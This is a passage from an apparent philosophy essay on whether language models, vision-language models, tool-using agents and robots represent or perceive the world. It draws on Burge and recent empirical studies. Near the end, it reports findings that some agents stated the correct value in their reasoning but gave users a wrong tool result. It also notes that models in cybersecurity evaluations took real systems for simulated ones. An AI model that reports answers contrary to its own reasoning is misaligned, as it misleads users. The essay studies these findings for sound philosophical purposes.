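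Burge extended his account to machines in "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds" (1998). In 1977, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. A computer had worked through 1,834 cases, and the full proof was too long for anyone to check by hand. Thomas Tymoczko argued that our knowledge of the theorem was empirical because it depended on the reliability of a machine.

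Burge disagreed. When we work through a long proof, we rely on our memory of having proved the earlier steps, and he didn't think this made mathematics an empirical study of our brains. He thought we could rely on Appel and Haken's computer in a similar way and have an a priori entitlement to believe the theorem, although evidence of a fault in the machine could defeat that entitlement. He later changed his mind about testimony, which seems to affect this claim too, because someone has to read the printout.

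Burge's argument is about people's entitlement to believe the four-color theorem, and it would work even if the computer represented nothing. It is also hard to extend to language models, because Appel and Haken knew what their program was doing at each stage and why, and no one yet knows this about a large neural network.

### A value that appears nowhere in the program

Computer code lets us test more directly whether a system has worked something out. Here is a short program:

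x = 3
repeat 4 times: x = x + 2

The value of x goes from 3 to 5, 7, 9 and finally 11. The number 11 doesn't appear in the program, so a reader can't get the answer by copying it from there. A reader who adds 2 one time too many will get the wrong answer, 13.

The program's formal result is that x ends at 11. This follows from the rules of the programming language, even if no one ever runs the program. Running it changes voltages in a chip and may make a screen display "11". A faulty chip might make the screen display something else, but the formal result would still be 11. A system could therefore be right about the formal result without any contact with a computer, whereas a prediction about the screen concerns the physical world.

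In *Evidence of Meaning in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023), Charles Jin and Martin Rinard looked for such unwritten values inside a small network they trained on programs that steer a robot around a grid. Before each program, the training text gave examples of the grid at the start and at the end, but never in between. While the trained network wrote new programs, a probe could extract facts about the robot partway through, such as the direction it was facing. Over the course of training, the network wrote correct programs more often when the probe was more accurate.

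As with Othello, the probe might have computed the robot's situation itself instead of reading it from the network's activations. To check, Jin and Rinard left the trained network unchanged, gave the commands new meanings, and trained a second probe to read what the robot's situation would have been under those meanings. If the probes were doing all the computation, the second should have done about as well as the first, but it did worse. This is good evidence that the network had computed something about the original meanings. It is weaker evidence that the network used this information, because Jin and Rinard did not edit the activations to see whether the programs changed.

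*How Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) studied models trained to work out the order of several objects after a series of swaps. The models learned one of two methods, and both combined groups of swaps instead of following the objects one swap at a time. A network can therefore get the right final value without having a state for every step, so a probe's failure to find the intermediate values 5, 7 and 9 would not show that the network had guessed 11.

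Bender and Koller anticipated part of this debate when they imagined a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without a compiler or example inputs and outputs. They argued that it could not be expected to work out what a program does. They accepted that real code often includes unit tests, which specify the result a piece of code should give. A test for our program might require x to end at 11. They thought a learner could use such tests to discover what the code means, but only if its developers had given it the ability to identify and interpret them.

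Jin and Rinard's network had examples of results in its training text but no built-in ability to interpret them, so their experiment counts against this last condition. It didn't test what a network could learn from code without such examples. That question has become less relevant to the models people use. For instance, Meta trained its Code World Model (2025) on records of how variables change while Python programs run. For our program, such a record would contain 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11.

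### What a proof checker corrects

Models can now solve much harder problems than these. The research organisation Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. In June 2026, it released *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a corrected version of the hardest part, in an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In September, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new model scored 98% on this version. A match with the stored answer is good evidence that the model's answer is right, but it doesn't verify the reasoning behind it.

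In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many of them come with proofs in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a small program can check step by step. When the check succeeds, we know that the conclusion follows from the axioms and definitions in the file. According to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors, so these remain unverified until mathematicians examine them.

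A proof checker can correct a model without any perception. If a proof assumes what it is supposed to prove, the checker rejects it, even if every rater found it convincing. Formal proofs therefore have a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of a particular proof. This is an advantage over the consensus theory of truth, on which a model and its raters could not all be wrong together.

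But the checker doesn't test whether a formula means what readers think it means. In Lean's main library, 1 / 0 = 0 is a theorem, because the library defines division by zero that way for convenience. A student who read "/" as ordinary division would misunderstand the theorem, although the proof is correct.

Shapiro and colleagues discuss Shapiro's argument that algorithms work on strings of symbols and concern numbers only through a notation, a claim Michael Rescorla disputes. To adapt one of their examples, suppose the numerals 0, 2, 4 and 6 stood for the primes 2, 3, 5 and 7, and so on, while the odd numerals stood for all the other numbers in order. A program that checks whether a numeral ends in an even digit would then test for prime numbers instead of even ones. The program itself would be unchanged, so its steps alone can't determine which of the two properties it tests for.

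A wider range of calculations helps to rule out the strange notation. If "+" keeps its usual meaning, the formula 2 + 2 = 4 would mean that 3 + 3 = 5, which is false. Someone could make the formula true by reinterpreting "+" as well. The same move makes Newman's objection so damaging to claims about the physical world, but it may be harmless in arithmetic. Benacerraf argued that being the number three is nothing more than having a certain place in a sequence. If he was right, a reinterpretation that preserves every arithmetical relation is still about numbers. A network of inferences therefore has a much better chance of being about numbers than of being about cups.

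Someone who holds that formal manipulation isn't representation can still appeal to Burge's standard of explanation, because we can explain a model's success by saying that its formulas followed from the axioms, without mentioning whether they were true. Provability and truth differ, since Gödel's theorem, which Luke wrongly credited to Peano, shows that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some true arithmetical statements unproved. Training that rewards a model only for passing a proof checker favours provable formulas, and favours true ones only if they are provable. By Williams's reasoning about the frog and Warsaw, the model's task would then be to produce proofs.

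Such a model may still represent something. Mathematicians also depend on proofs, and we don't usually deny that they have beliefs about numbers. But we have other evidence of their beliefs, since they choose axioms because they think them true of numbers, and they reject definitions that miss what they had in mind. We would have some reason to think a model had a view about the subject, and not just about the rules, if it objected to a flawed definition that the checker had accepted and we couldn't explain this by its having read similar objections.

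### Counting apples

Perception becomes relevant again when we apply arithmetic to the world. Suppose Ana tells a text-only model that she had three apples in a bowl and added four, and the model answers that the bowl now holds seven. This answer relies on the sum 3 + 4 = 7, which is correct whatever is in the bowl. But the answer is also about the bowl, and it would be false if Ben had since eaten one of the apples.

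Some philosophers think that such uses belong to the nature of numbers. Snyder, Samuels and Shapiro (2019), in *Hale's argument from transitive counting*, discuss Frege's Constraint, which requires a definition of numbers to have their main empirical applications built into it. Bob Hale and Crispin Wright use it to defend a definition based on Hume's Principle:

the number of Fs = the number of Gs exactly when the Fs and the Gs pair off one to one

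Neo-Fregeans such as Bob Hale base arithmetic on Hume's Principle, by which two collections have the same number exactly when their members can be paired one to one. They prefer this to the Dedekind–Peano axioms, which describe the natural numbers as a sequence with a first member and a next member after each one. Hale argued that the main use of these numbers is to answer questions that begin with "how many". If he was right, a model that could only prove theorems from the Dedekind–Peano axioms would lack the part of our concept of number that covers what numbers are for.

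A text-only model could learn arithmetic without perception, because not everything that can be counted is a physical object. It could count the primes below ten, of which there are four, or the number of times the word "apple" appears in Ana's message. To have a belief about how many apples are in Ana's bowl, though, it would need a state that is about the bowl and the apples, and getting the arithmetic right doesn't give it one.

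## Does adding a separately trained image encoder make a language model a perceiver?

Suppose Ana sends a photograph of her bowl instead of describing it. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, may answer that the bowl holds seven apples. Light from the apples has affected the system through a camera. If this makes the model a perceiver, it meets even the own-perception requirement. But engineers often build such a model by joining two networks trained separately, so we must ask which part, if any, has a perceptual constancy, and whether the parts together form one perceiver.

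### From a photograph to tokens

Many open models have three parts. An image encoder divides the photograph into small patches and turns each into a vector. A connector, usually a small network, converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for tokens. The language model then processes them together with the question and writes an answer. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) calls this a popular design and studies it in the Qwen-VL, Pixtral and LLaVA models.

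The encoder has usually done most of its learning before anyone connects it to the language model. CLIP, for example, learned from images with captions. Coelho Mollo and Millière explain that in this kind of training, a network predicts whether an image and a caption belong together, and so learns to give nearby vectors to images and captions with related content. Other encoders, such as DINOv2, learn from images alone. One common technique is to crop an image in different ways or shift its colours, and train the encoder to give the altered copies similar vectors.

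In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) mainly studied models in which training changed only the connector between the image encoder and the language model. The developers of Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL also adjusted the encoder to work with the rest of the system. In a more unified design, a single network learns from images and text together from the start. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish enough about their leading models to show which design they use, so findings about the open models may not apply to these models.

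### Where could a constancy sit?

Any one of the three parts could produce a constancy, or several could produce it together. Looking at what each part's training rewarded helps in working out which.

Training an encoder to match images with captions rewards it for recovering surface colour or size only when the match depends on them. Suppose a white cup under an orange lamp reflects orange light to the camera. If the caption is "a white cup", separating the cup's colour from the lamp's can help the encoder match it to the image. But if the caption is "my breakfast", the encoder can match it without working out the cup's colour. Captions mention size even less often than colour.

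Training on images alone has a different weakness. If the training rewards an encoder for ignoring shifts in colour, the encoder may learn to give the same vector to a white cup in orange light and an orange cup in white light. Its response would be very stable, but it would lack colour constancy because it could not tell the two cups apart.

Engineers can also train for surface colour directly. *Human-Aligned Evaluation of a Pixel-wise DNN Color Constancy Model* (2026) reports that a network built for this purpose reproduced patterns in human performance, while networks that estimate the colour of the light did not. People are poor at judging the colour of the light, even when they see surface colours well.

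The connector and the language model usually learn from questions and answers about images. This rewards a right answer however the system reaches it, so it could produce a constancy that the encoder lacks. Two studies suggest that the language model does some of the visual work:

- *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that the language model refined the information it received. Its internal states were better than its visual input for matching parts of objects across images, although some of the visual information inside it made the model's perception worse.
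- Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, limited how much CLIP's vectors reflected the surrounding image. The language model largely made up for the loss.

### What the encoder contains and what the model reports

Fu and colleagues compared encoders with the complete models built on them. One task used two photographs of the same scene, taken in different light or from different viewpoints. The first had one dot, and the second had four, one of them at the matching point. To test the encoder alone, the researchers compared its vector for the first dot with its vectors for the other four and picked the most similar. To test the complete model, they asked it which dot matched. They then repeated the question with a blank image.

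The table gives the share of correct answers for DINOv2 on three tasks.

| Task | Encoder alone | Complete model | Complete model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a point across light or viewpoint | 82% | 17% | 25% |
| Say which of two objects is closer | 89% | 65% | 60% |
| Pick out the image with a different object | 60% | 32% | 31% |

On the first task, the complete model did worse than random guessing among four options, even though its encoder carried enough information to be right four times out of five. The researchers could still read that information from the connector and from most layers of the language model. In the terms used for the Othello network, the match was decodable, but the model did not use it. On most tasks, training the language model further helped more than training the encoder or the connector further.

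Matching a point across changes in light is close to perceptual constancy, but it may need only a distinctive pattern of edges around the point, not the colour or shape of a surface. The depth comparison also favours the encoder, because Fu and colleagues trained an extra component to read depth from the encoder's vectors.

These language models are old, but the study found the same kind of drop in the Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL models of the time, whose developers had adjusted the encoders to suit the language models. *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) gave three leading models 51 tests that psychologists use on people. The models recognised objects very well, but their deficits in more basic visual abilities would be clinically significant in a person.

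### What ConstancyBench measured

*Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested constancies more directly. Its ConstancyBench has 236 experiments on shape, colour and size, most using photographs or videos. Across 155 models, the average score was 72% for shape, 59% for colour and 58% for size. The best model overall, OpenAI's o1, scored 97% for shape, 82% for colour and 93% for size.

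The study concludes that shape constancy appears even in smaller models, while colour and size constancy depend strongly on scale. Its figures support this for size but not for colour. For each tenfold increase in the number of parameters, accuracy rose by about 13 percentage points on size and about 10 on both shape and colour, although colour was harder than shape. Qwen2-VL-2B, with only about two billion parameters, scored 90% on colour, better than o1.

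The individual scores also imply that only 30 of the experiments were about shape, compared with 50 about colour and 156 about size. The shape questions may have been easier. Human scores would help settle this, but the study doesn't include any.

### Seeing the plate or knowing about plates

A model can answer correctly without using perceptual constancy. If someone asks whether a plate photographed from the side is round, the model can say yes because most plates are round. Sun, Wang and colleagues raise this problem themselves when they ask whether the models discount physical changes or just reflect the range of their training data.

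The simplest control is to remove the image. In an informal test in *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025), researchers asked several models which of four things an image showed, but supplied no image. GPT-5 chose a person's arm and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose a purple and white striped wall. Another model reported a red and white striped wall, which wasn't among the options.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran this control on a larger scale. They tested four leading models of late 2025 on six widely used sets of questions about images and videos. Without the images, the models kept on average 70–80% of the accuracy they had with them. They also trained a small text-only model on a set of questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same set, it beat the leading vision-language models, and it beat radiologists by more than ten percentage points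 on average.

Lucky guesses account for part of the 70–80%. On a test with four options per question, guessing would score 25% on average, almost a third of the score of a model that got 80% with the images. But guessing can't explain how a model without access to the X-rays beat radiologists, so the questions themselves must have given away many of the answers.

Some tests have this fault, but better ones exist. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) gave a model 522 visual tasks without the images, three times each. The model passed 67 of them at least once, but only four on all three attempts.

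A question may fail to test constancy even if no one can answer it without the image. A model might use the photograph only to recognise a plate, then answer "round" because plates usually are. A second control is therefore to change the object so that the usual answer is wrong, for instance by replacing the round plate with an oval one. A model with shape constancy should change its answer for the oval plate and give the same answer about a round plate from every angle.

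In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) used this kind of control on visual illusions. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because large circles surround one and small circles surround the other. Text and images online often explain that the two are equal. The researchers altered 27 such illusions so that the well-known answer was false. A model got credit for an image only if it correctly answered both a question, such as whether the circles were the same size, and its opposite.

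GPT-5 scored 92% on the original illusions and 4% on the altered ones. When the researchers removed the surrounding pattern that causes the illusion, it scored 97% on the originals and 52% on the altered images. So it had some difficulty comparing the shapes, but the familiar pattern made its answers on the altered images much worse. Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, scored 46% on the original illusions and 51% on the altered ones.

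Telling GPT-5 to ignore what it already knew raised its score on altered images of size illusions by 64 percentage points but lowered its score on the originals by 84. The study interprets the gain as evidence that the model could see the difference after all. However, a model that merely switched its usual answer from "the same" to "different" would show the same pattern without using any more information from the images.

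### A fairer test with unfamiliar objects

*AppCon-Bench* (Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia, 2026) avoids familiar answers by using computer-generated objects with different surface materials. In its simplest task, a participant sees a reference object and chooses which of two others has the same material. The reference differs from both options in either lighting or shape. General knowledge about plates or illusions doesn't help, because the right choice depends on the particular surfaces shown.

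The researchers tested 12 open models and 420 people, with 84 people on each of five tasks. On the simplest task, the best model, Qwen3.8-27B, chose correctly 77% of the time, compared with 80% for people. It did slightly better than people when the light changed (80% to 77%) but worse when the shape changed (74% to 83%). LLaVA-1.6, an older model, scored 50%, the same as guessing.

The best model's mistakes also resembled people's to some extent. It tended to have trouble with the same examples, and its judgments matched people's about which lighting made the same material look glossier. This is interesting evidence by Burge's standard. If researchers found a process in the model that normally separated material from light but failed in unusual light, it would resemble the process that makes coal look white under a hidden lamp.

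No one has found such a process yet. The simplest task also allows participants to choose whichever option looks more similar, without deciding what either is made of. In another task, participants had to say whether two objects had the same material and whether they differed in gloss and in how metallic they looked. For pairs with different material properties, Qwen answered "same material" 40% of the time even when it had reported both differences, compared with 14% for people. Qwen's judgements about appearance therefore influenced its judgements about material less than people's did.

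### Whose perception would it be?

Even if researchers found a process in the encoder that separated material from light, we would still need to know whether the model perceived the material or only had a part that responded to it. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge holds that the processes leading to perception happen below the level of the individual and are not something the individual does, but that the perceptual states they produce necessarily belong to the whole organism. These states let an animal represent goals, obstacles and threats, and so guide its actions.

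The encoder is like a person's visual system if we treat the complete model as the individual. But the language model, if we treat it alone as the individual, is more like someone who learns the temperature from a weather station's measurements without feeling it.

Some objections to treating the complete model as the individual are inconclusive because they would also apply to people. The language model can't inspect how the encoder works, but people can't inspect the early stages of their own vision either. No one can say how much light falls on a particular spot on their retina. Burge also says that perceptual systems work relatively independently of belief and language, so we should expect a perceiver to have a division between visual processing and the rest of the system.

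The encoder's separate training also doesn't seem decisive, nor does the fact that engineers can use it with other language models. Engineers also design cochlear implants separately from the people who use them, and can replace them, yet people with implants hear. How the rest of the system uses the encoder's output matters more.

The comparison with human vision fails here for the models Fu and colleagues tested. People have no access to many intermediate stages of vision, but they can normally use the result. Ana can't say how her visual system worked out which point in one photograph matches a point in another, but she can point to it. In the tested models, researchers could measure the encoder's result, but the model's answers hardly depended on it. If a person could neither report a match nor act on it, we would have little reason to attribute it to the person rather than to some part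 of the brain.

If the encoder's result belongs to the encoder alone, it may not be perception, because Burge assigns perception to individuals and an encoder has no aims or behaviour of its own. The language model would then be receiving the output of a device that registers light. It couldn't meet even the shared-perception requirement through the encoder, though it would still meet it through its training text.

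Asadi and colleagues found that, in more than 60% of cases on average, models such as GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 confidently described details of images that no one had supplied. This raises another doubt about whether such models perceive, since people with their eyes shut don't usually describe a room as though they could see it. However, people with Anton syndrome, a rare result of brain damage, describe things they can't see and deny that they are blind. The models' false descriptions show that a fluent description is poor evidence of perception. They don't show that a model fails to perceive the images it does receive, just as Anton syndrome doesn't show that other people never see.

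Qwen3.8's results on materials are better evidence for treating the complete model as one perceiver. Its choices varied with the surfaces in the image, so information from the encoder must have affected what the whole system did. But choosing an answer is very limited behaviour, and Burge's link between perception and action is easier to apply to an animal, or perhaps a robot, than to a system that only answers questions. We may also need a separate verdict for each capacity, as with taste and touch on the tongue, because a model might perceive the gloss of a surface but only register its depth.

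### Do the older states gain an anchor?

The language model in such a system has usually learned from text first. Newman's objection showed that a network of inferences needs something outside it to fix which relations it is about. If the complete model perceived that a cup was left of a plate, that perception might fix which relation "left" refers to in what the model had learned from text.

Images can't provide this anchor just by ruling out other interpretations. In a mirror image of our world, mirror-image cameras would take mirror-image photographs but record the pixels in reverse order, so the files would contain the same numbers as ours. A model therefore couldn't use images to tell the two worlds apart, any more than it could use text. People couldn't tell them apart by sight either, so for a follower of Burge, the anchor would have to come from perceiving what is actually in front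 of the camera.

Adding images also doesn't guarantee that the states the language model already had are about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for this, because what matters is whether a state has the function of carrying information about something in the world.

An anchor would also reach the older states only if the system used them when processing images. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) reports that a combined model can fail to recognise a concept that both its parts have learned, if the concept was missing from the paired training data. For example, an encoder might separate elms from beeches, and a language model might have learned a great deal about both trees, but the combined model might still fail to name an elm if no training example paired a picture of one with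 the word. Its older state for "elm" would then be no more connected to elms than before.

Further evidence suggests that the connection between the two parts is often weak:

- Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, in *Too Late to Recall*, note that many vision-language models recall facts less well than the language models inside them. To answer a factual question about a picture, a model has to identify what the picture shows and then recall the fact, and the first step doesn't always lead to the second.
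- *A failure of Imagination* examined tasks that models did better with an image than with text alone. When the same tasks came as text, the models failed to make use of their visual representations, although further training helped.

Chalmers reports that the text-only and multimodal versions of GPT-4 scored similarly on written tests such as law exams. These scores are weak evidence about anchoring, because a state could gain a connection to the world without improving the model's answers. In Putnam's Twin Earth example, two thinkers write identical sentences about different liquids.

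The better question is whether the model uses the same internal state when it responds to an elm in a photograph and when it reads the word "elm". Researchers could test this by changing the state and checking whether the model's answers about pictures and text changed together. If they did, and if the model perceives elms at all, its understanding of the word might rest partly on its own perception. It would still not perceive an elm that Ana mentions without sending a photograph. Her sentence would have to connect it to that tree, as it does when she writes to a friend.

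## Do tool outputs and retrieved documents work like perception?

If Ana's thermometer is online, a model can find out how warm her living room is by requesting a reading, without her having to describe or photograph the room. Developers call a language model that uses tools this way an agent. It writes a command in a fixed format, ordinary software runs it and adds the reply to the token sequence, and the model then writes its next command or its answer. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes ReAct, an influential version of this loop in which the model also writes out some reasoning between commands.

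The proximal stimulus is still a sequence of tokens. But the agent can choose what to ask about, and the reply can depend on how things are at that moment.

### Readings, results and documents

Some tool outputs are instrument readings, such as "20 C". Others report the result of the agent's own action, such as "file saved", and some are documents that people wrote, such as a news article.

Of tool outputs and retrieved documents, instrument readings are the most like perception. Words are often decoupled from what they refer to, as Williams pointed out, but a working thermometer responds only to the temperature around it now. Unlike a forecast of an eclipse, its readings also meet Burge's condition that the thing perceived must cause the perception.

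However, a bare number doesn't identify a room. The reply probably reads "living room: 20 C", and Ana typed "living room" when she installed the sensor. If she moves the sensor to the kitchen and forgets to rename it, the label will be wrong. So even a reading usually includes some testimony. The reading also gives no direction or distance. To find a hot radiator, the agent would have to compare several sensors, which is the serial sampling that Burge contrasts with perception.

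An agent that uses tools receives reports of results in place of direct feedback from its actions. Ana sees and feels a cup reach the table when she puts it down, whereas an agent that saves a file receives a message from a program. *Verified Tool Calls* points out that most work on agents assumes these messages are accurate, although they may be missing, late or inconsistent with the system's state. The agent can check by opening the file and receiving its contents, which is closer contact than any report could give it with a cup. A proof checker's verdict is also feedback, but it concerns a formal proof rather than a physical thing.

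Retrieved documents are testimony, so they raise the same questions about borrowed reference as the training text. But they can be newer than that text, and the agent can look for a second source. Some tool outputs mix testimony with measurements, as when a search tool summarises weather readings along with several people's articles about them.

### Twenty degrees in three units

Suppose three sensors in Ana's living room report 68 F, 20 C and 293 K. The conversions are

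C = (F − 32) × 5/9

K = C + 273.15

68°F is (68 − 32) × 5/9 = 20°C, and 20°C is 20 + 273.15 = 293.15 K, so the three readings agree to the nearest degree. An agent that treats them alike needs only a rule for converting between notations, as it does for "seven" and "VII". It doesn't have to distinguish the room's temperature from anything else that affects the sensors.

Some models don't seem to use a common scale even for this kind of task. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) tested open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The models made more mistakes when the two quantities were close. When two metric lengths were within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, the true difference between them accounted for only 2% of the variation in one small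 model's preferences. Two crude cues, which number was larger and which unit was larger, accounted for 76%. When the researchers edited activations linked to these cues, the answers shifted accordingly.

The study covered length and mass, not temperature, and the models had to answer without writing out the conversion. An agent that writes out the formula could avoid the problem. But if a model gives the right answer about two units, we can't assume it has a single internal state for the quantity.

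### A sensor beside a heater

Now suppose a sensor reads 26 C because it sits beside a heater that warms it by 6 degrees. Then

reading = room temperature + warming from the heater

so 26 = 20 + 6. As with reflectance and illumination, the reading alone doesn't fix either part. It could also come from a room at 26 degrees with the heater off, or from a room at 23 degrees with the heater on low and adding 3. No conversion of units would help.

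| Reading | Heater | Room temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 20 C | Off | 20 C |
| 26 C | On | 20 C |
| 26 C | Off | 26 C |

To get all three right, an agent has to give the same estimate for different readings and different estimates for the same reading. This is much closer to constancy. In *Perceptual constancy*, Buccella (2020) describes and rejects a traditional view that perception recovers the properties of things from an ambiguous stimulus by a kind of discounting. On that view, the agent would be discounting the heater.

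It could also discover the heater's effect by experiment, which a model that only reads text can't do. If it switches off the heater and this sensor's reading soon falls to 20 while the reading from one across the room doesn't change, the heater probably caused the extra 6 degrees.

Yet an engineer could get the same results by wiring the heater to a thermostat that subtracts 6 whenever the heater is on. We could explain how this thermostat works by its wiring and the subtraction, without mentioning accuracy, so by Burge's standard it would still only register the temperature rather than represent it. An agent would have a better claim to represent the room if it also coped with problems no one had prepared it for, such as sunlight on the sensor or a label with the wrong unit. That success would be harder to explain by a fixed rule, although a follower of Burge could still suspect the agent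 was repeating patterns from text about faulty thermometers.

### Does written reasoning count as constancy?

An agent would probably correct the reading in words, by writing, for example, "The heater adds 6 degrees, so the room is at about 20." In *Reply to Block*, Burge distinguishes propositional inference from transformations within the visual system and from the step from a perception to a perceptual belief. The agent's sentence looks like an inference. A photographer who measures the light from a wall and calculates its reflectance is also making an inference, whatever her visual system is doing at the same time. So on Burge's account, the agent's correction is not a perceptual constancy, even if it is accurate.

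Explicit reasoning could still produce a representation, just as people can have beliefs about recessions without perceiving them. But the agent's inference starts from premises about a heater and a room. If the agent's states for "heater" and "room" aren't about anything, the arithmetic can't produce a conclusion that is about Ana's living room. Explicit reasoning could therefore be evidence that an agent represents the room, but it can't be what first enables the agent to do so.

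The correction might instead happen inside the network, without any written steps. Researchers could look for it by varying the reading and the heater separately, probing the activations for the room's temperature, and editing any encoding of it they found to see whether the agent's heating decisions changed. This process would be automatic, like Burge's constancies. But the same layers would also process text on every other subject, so the process might not be specific to temperature in the way Burge requires.

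A network built for sensor signals is a better candidate for a perceptual system. *Penetrative AI* (2023) proposed converting many kinds of sensor data into text, so that language models could apply their general knowledge to it. *Wearable AI in the Era of Large Sensor Models* (2026) describes several health systems that work like this, but warns that signals from wearable devices are continuous and noisy, without natural divisions like those between words. According to *SensorLM* (2025), standard methods either overwhelm the language model with data or lose detail. Its own models learned to connect signals with language by training on over 59 million hours of recordings from more than 103,000 people.

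*Learning Transferable Sensor Models via Language-Informed Pretraining* (2026) joined a sensor encoder to a small language model. The system beat two others of similar size, including SensorLM, on all four sets of questions about sensor signals, one of which covered electrical recordings of the heart. These scores don't show constancy, because a system can answer questions about a recording without separating the heart's activity from the conditions of measurement. A better test would check whether it recognised the same heart rhythm after the electrodes had slipped or the wearer had started to run.

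### How agents treat a wrong reading

Several recent experiments tested whether agents notice when a tool returns something false. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, gave six models 24 multi-step tasks. In some trials a tool returned an explicit error message, and in others it returned a normal-looking reply with wrong content, such as a number off by 20 to 60%.

Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message, 58.8% of those with wrong content, and 26.8% of those in which the experiment introduced no fault. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error message and not to the content of a reply. This goes slightly too far, since they treated the result as a problem more than twice as often with wrong content as with no fault. The models tested were also smaller or older than today's best.

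Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, measured how often false content reached an agent's final answer. When they put a plausible false answer into search results, 14 models repeated it 68.0% of the time on average. When they changed an arithmetic program's output by 1 to 100%, the models repeated the wrong number 35.5% of the time, and 33.5% of the time on problems the models had solved correctly without the tool. Four stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, were tested only on search, and each repeated the false answer about half the time.

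The content of a result affected whether the models accepted it, since they rejected wrong numbers more often when the sign was reversed too. The source also mattered, because the same wrong results had much less influence when the user supplied them than when they came from the program. In some cases, an agent questioned the tool in its written reasoning and even stated the right value, then gave the user the wrong one. So even if an agent writes down the right correction for the heater, we have to check that the agent uses it.

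A system that is easy to fool can still perceive, because the coal under the hidden lamp fools people too. But these experiments didn't reveal any process in the agents comparable to the one behind that illusion. They weren't designed to, because nothing in the replies explained the error the way the heater explains the 26 degrees. They tested whether agents suspect a wrong value, not whether they can separate a thing from the circumstances of measurement.

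### Do instruments need a perceiver behind them?

A defender of the own-perception requirement can say that instruments extend perception only for someone who already perceives. A nurse who sees a thermometer's display already knows from experience what warm and cold feel like. The instrument makes her judgement more precise, but it isn't her first contact with heat.

Chalmers and Andy Clark have argued that some thinking extends into tools. Chalmers says that thinkers connect to these tools through perception and action, and that the argument assumes some thinking doesn't extend beyond the thinker. This fits the idea that there must already be a mind for an instrument to extend, but it doesn't show that this mind must already perceive. If Chalmers's pure thinker/talker is possible, it could receive thermometer readings as text, just as it receives sentences about Obama.

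On a more permissive view, a system perceives if it has a reliable causal input and can correct for the circumstances. Chalmers's broad standard counts text input as sensing, but Burge holds that perceiving takes more than sensing. If correction is all that must be added, it is hard to exclude the thermostat that subtracts 6. Defenders of the permissive view could accept that this thermostat perceives the room's temperature, but their threshold would then be far lower than Burge's.

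A third view treats tool outputs as evidence for inference and never as perception. Chalmers thinks a pure thinker/talker could notice patterns in its inputs and form theories about the world that produces them. An agent has more evidence, because it can act and find out which replies change. Of the three views, this one best fits agents that read tool outputs as text, since they receive a temperature in the same form as a rumour or a sum and can reason about each in the same way. The view allows for beliefs about the room, just as an astronomer can have beliefs about the centre of the sun without perceiving it. But it assumes that the agent can already represent things, which a defender of the own-perception requirement will deny.

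### Up-to-date replies and simulated rooms

Tools do solve one problem with training on text, which is that a model's knowledge becomes outdated. If Poland moved its capital, an agent could look up the new one before being retrained. But Yang and colleagues found that agents accepted false search results more often for facts that change quickly. This is partly sensible, because a model's own answer about such facts is more likely to be out of date.

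But models that readily accept new information can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Without searching, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, and several changed their answer to Albert II after reading false search results. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) reports that agents can do worse with persistent misleading feedback than with no feedback.

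Current contact with the world also affects what an agent's states could be about. When the agent reads Ana's thermometer, its state depends on one particular room, and the next reading will fall if that room cools. If the agent can think "the room this reading came from", it can single out Ana's living room even in Strawson's doubled universe.

However, a developer could replace the thermometer with a program that returns "20 C". The agent would receive the same tokens, even though there would be no room. In Kraishan's experiments, for instance, the agents worked with file systems and trading accounts that existed only as objects in a Python program. A reply about an account balance could be right or wrong about a value stored in the program, but not about anyone's money.

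Readings from a real thermometer may still connect an agent to a real room. Ana could have a hallucination that exactly matched her view of the cup, but on Burge's account she still perceives the cup when it is there and causes her experience. The agent's connection to the room likewise depends on where the reading came from, which the agent may not be able to tell from a single reply. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), models in some of its tests took real systems for simulated ones, although Anthropic later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they said. An agent can look for signs of a simulation, such as a room that stays at exactly 20 degrees in January with the heating off and the windows open, but a more careful developer would make the simulated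 room get colder.

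## Does a robot body settle the question?

An agent that reads a thermometer gets the room's temperature as text. A robot can receive light from Ana's cup, reach for the cup and pick it up. If it perceives anything, it can also act on what it perceives, as animals do.

### From a picture to a movement

A vision-language-action model usually starts as a vision-language model. Developers train it further on recordings of robots at work, so that it turns camera images and an instruction into movements.

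Two early examples, RT-2 and OpenVLA, predicted movements as tokens, according to *EgoStudy* (2026). According to *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), OpenVLA's developers divided each dimension of movement into 256 steps and replaced the 256 least used tokens in the language model's vocabulary with these steps. The model then learned from more than 970,000 recordings to predict the next movement token as it had predicted the next word.

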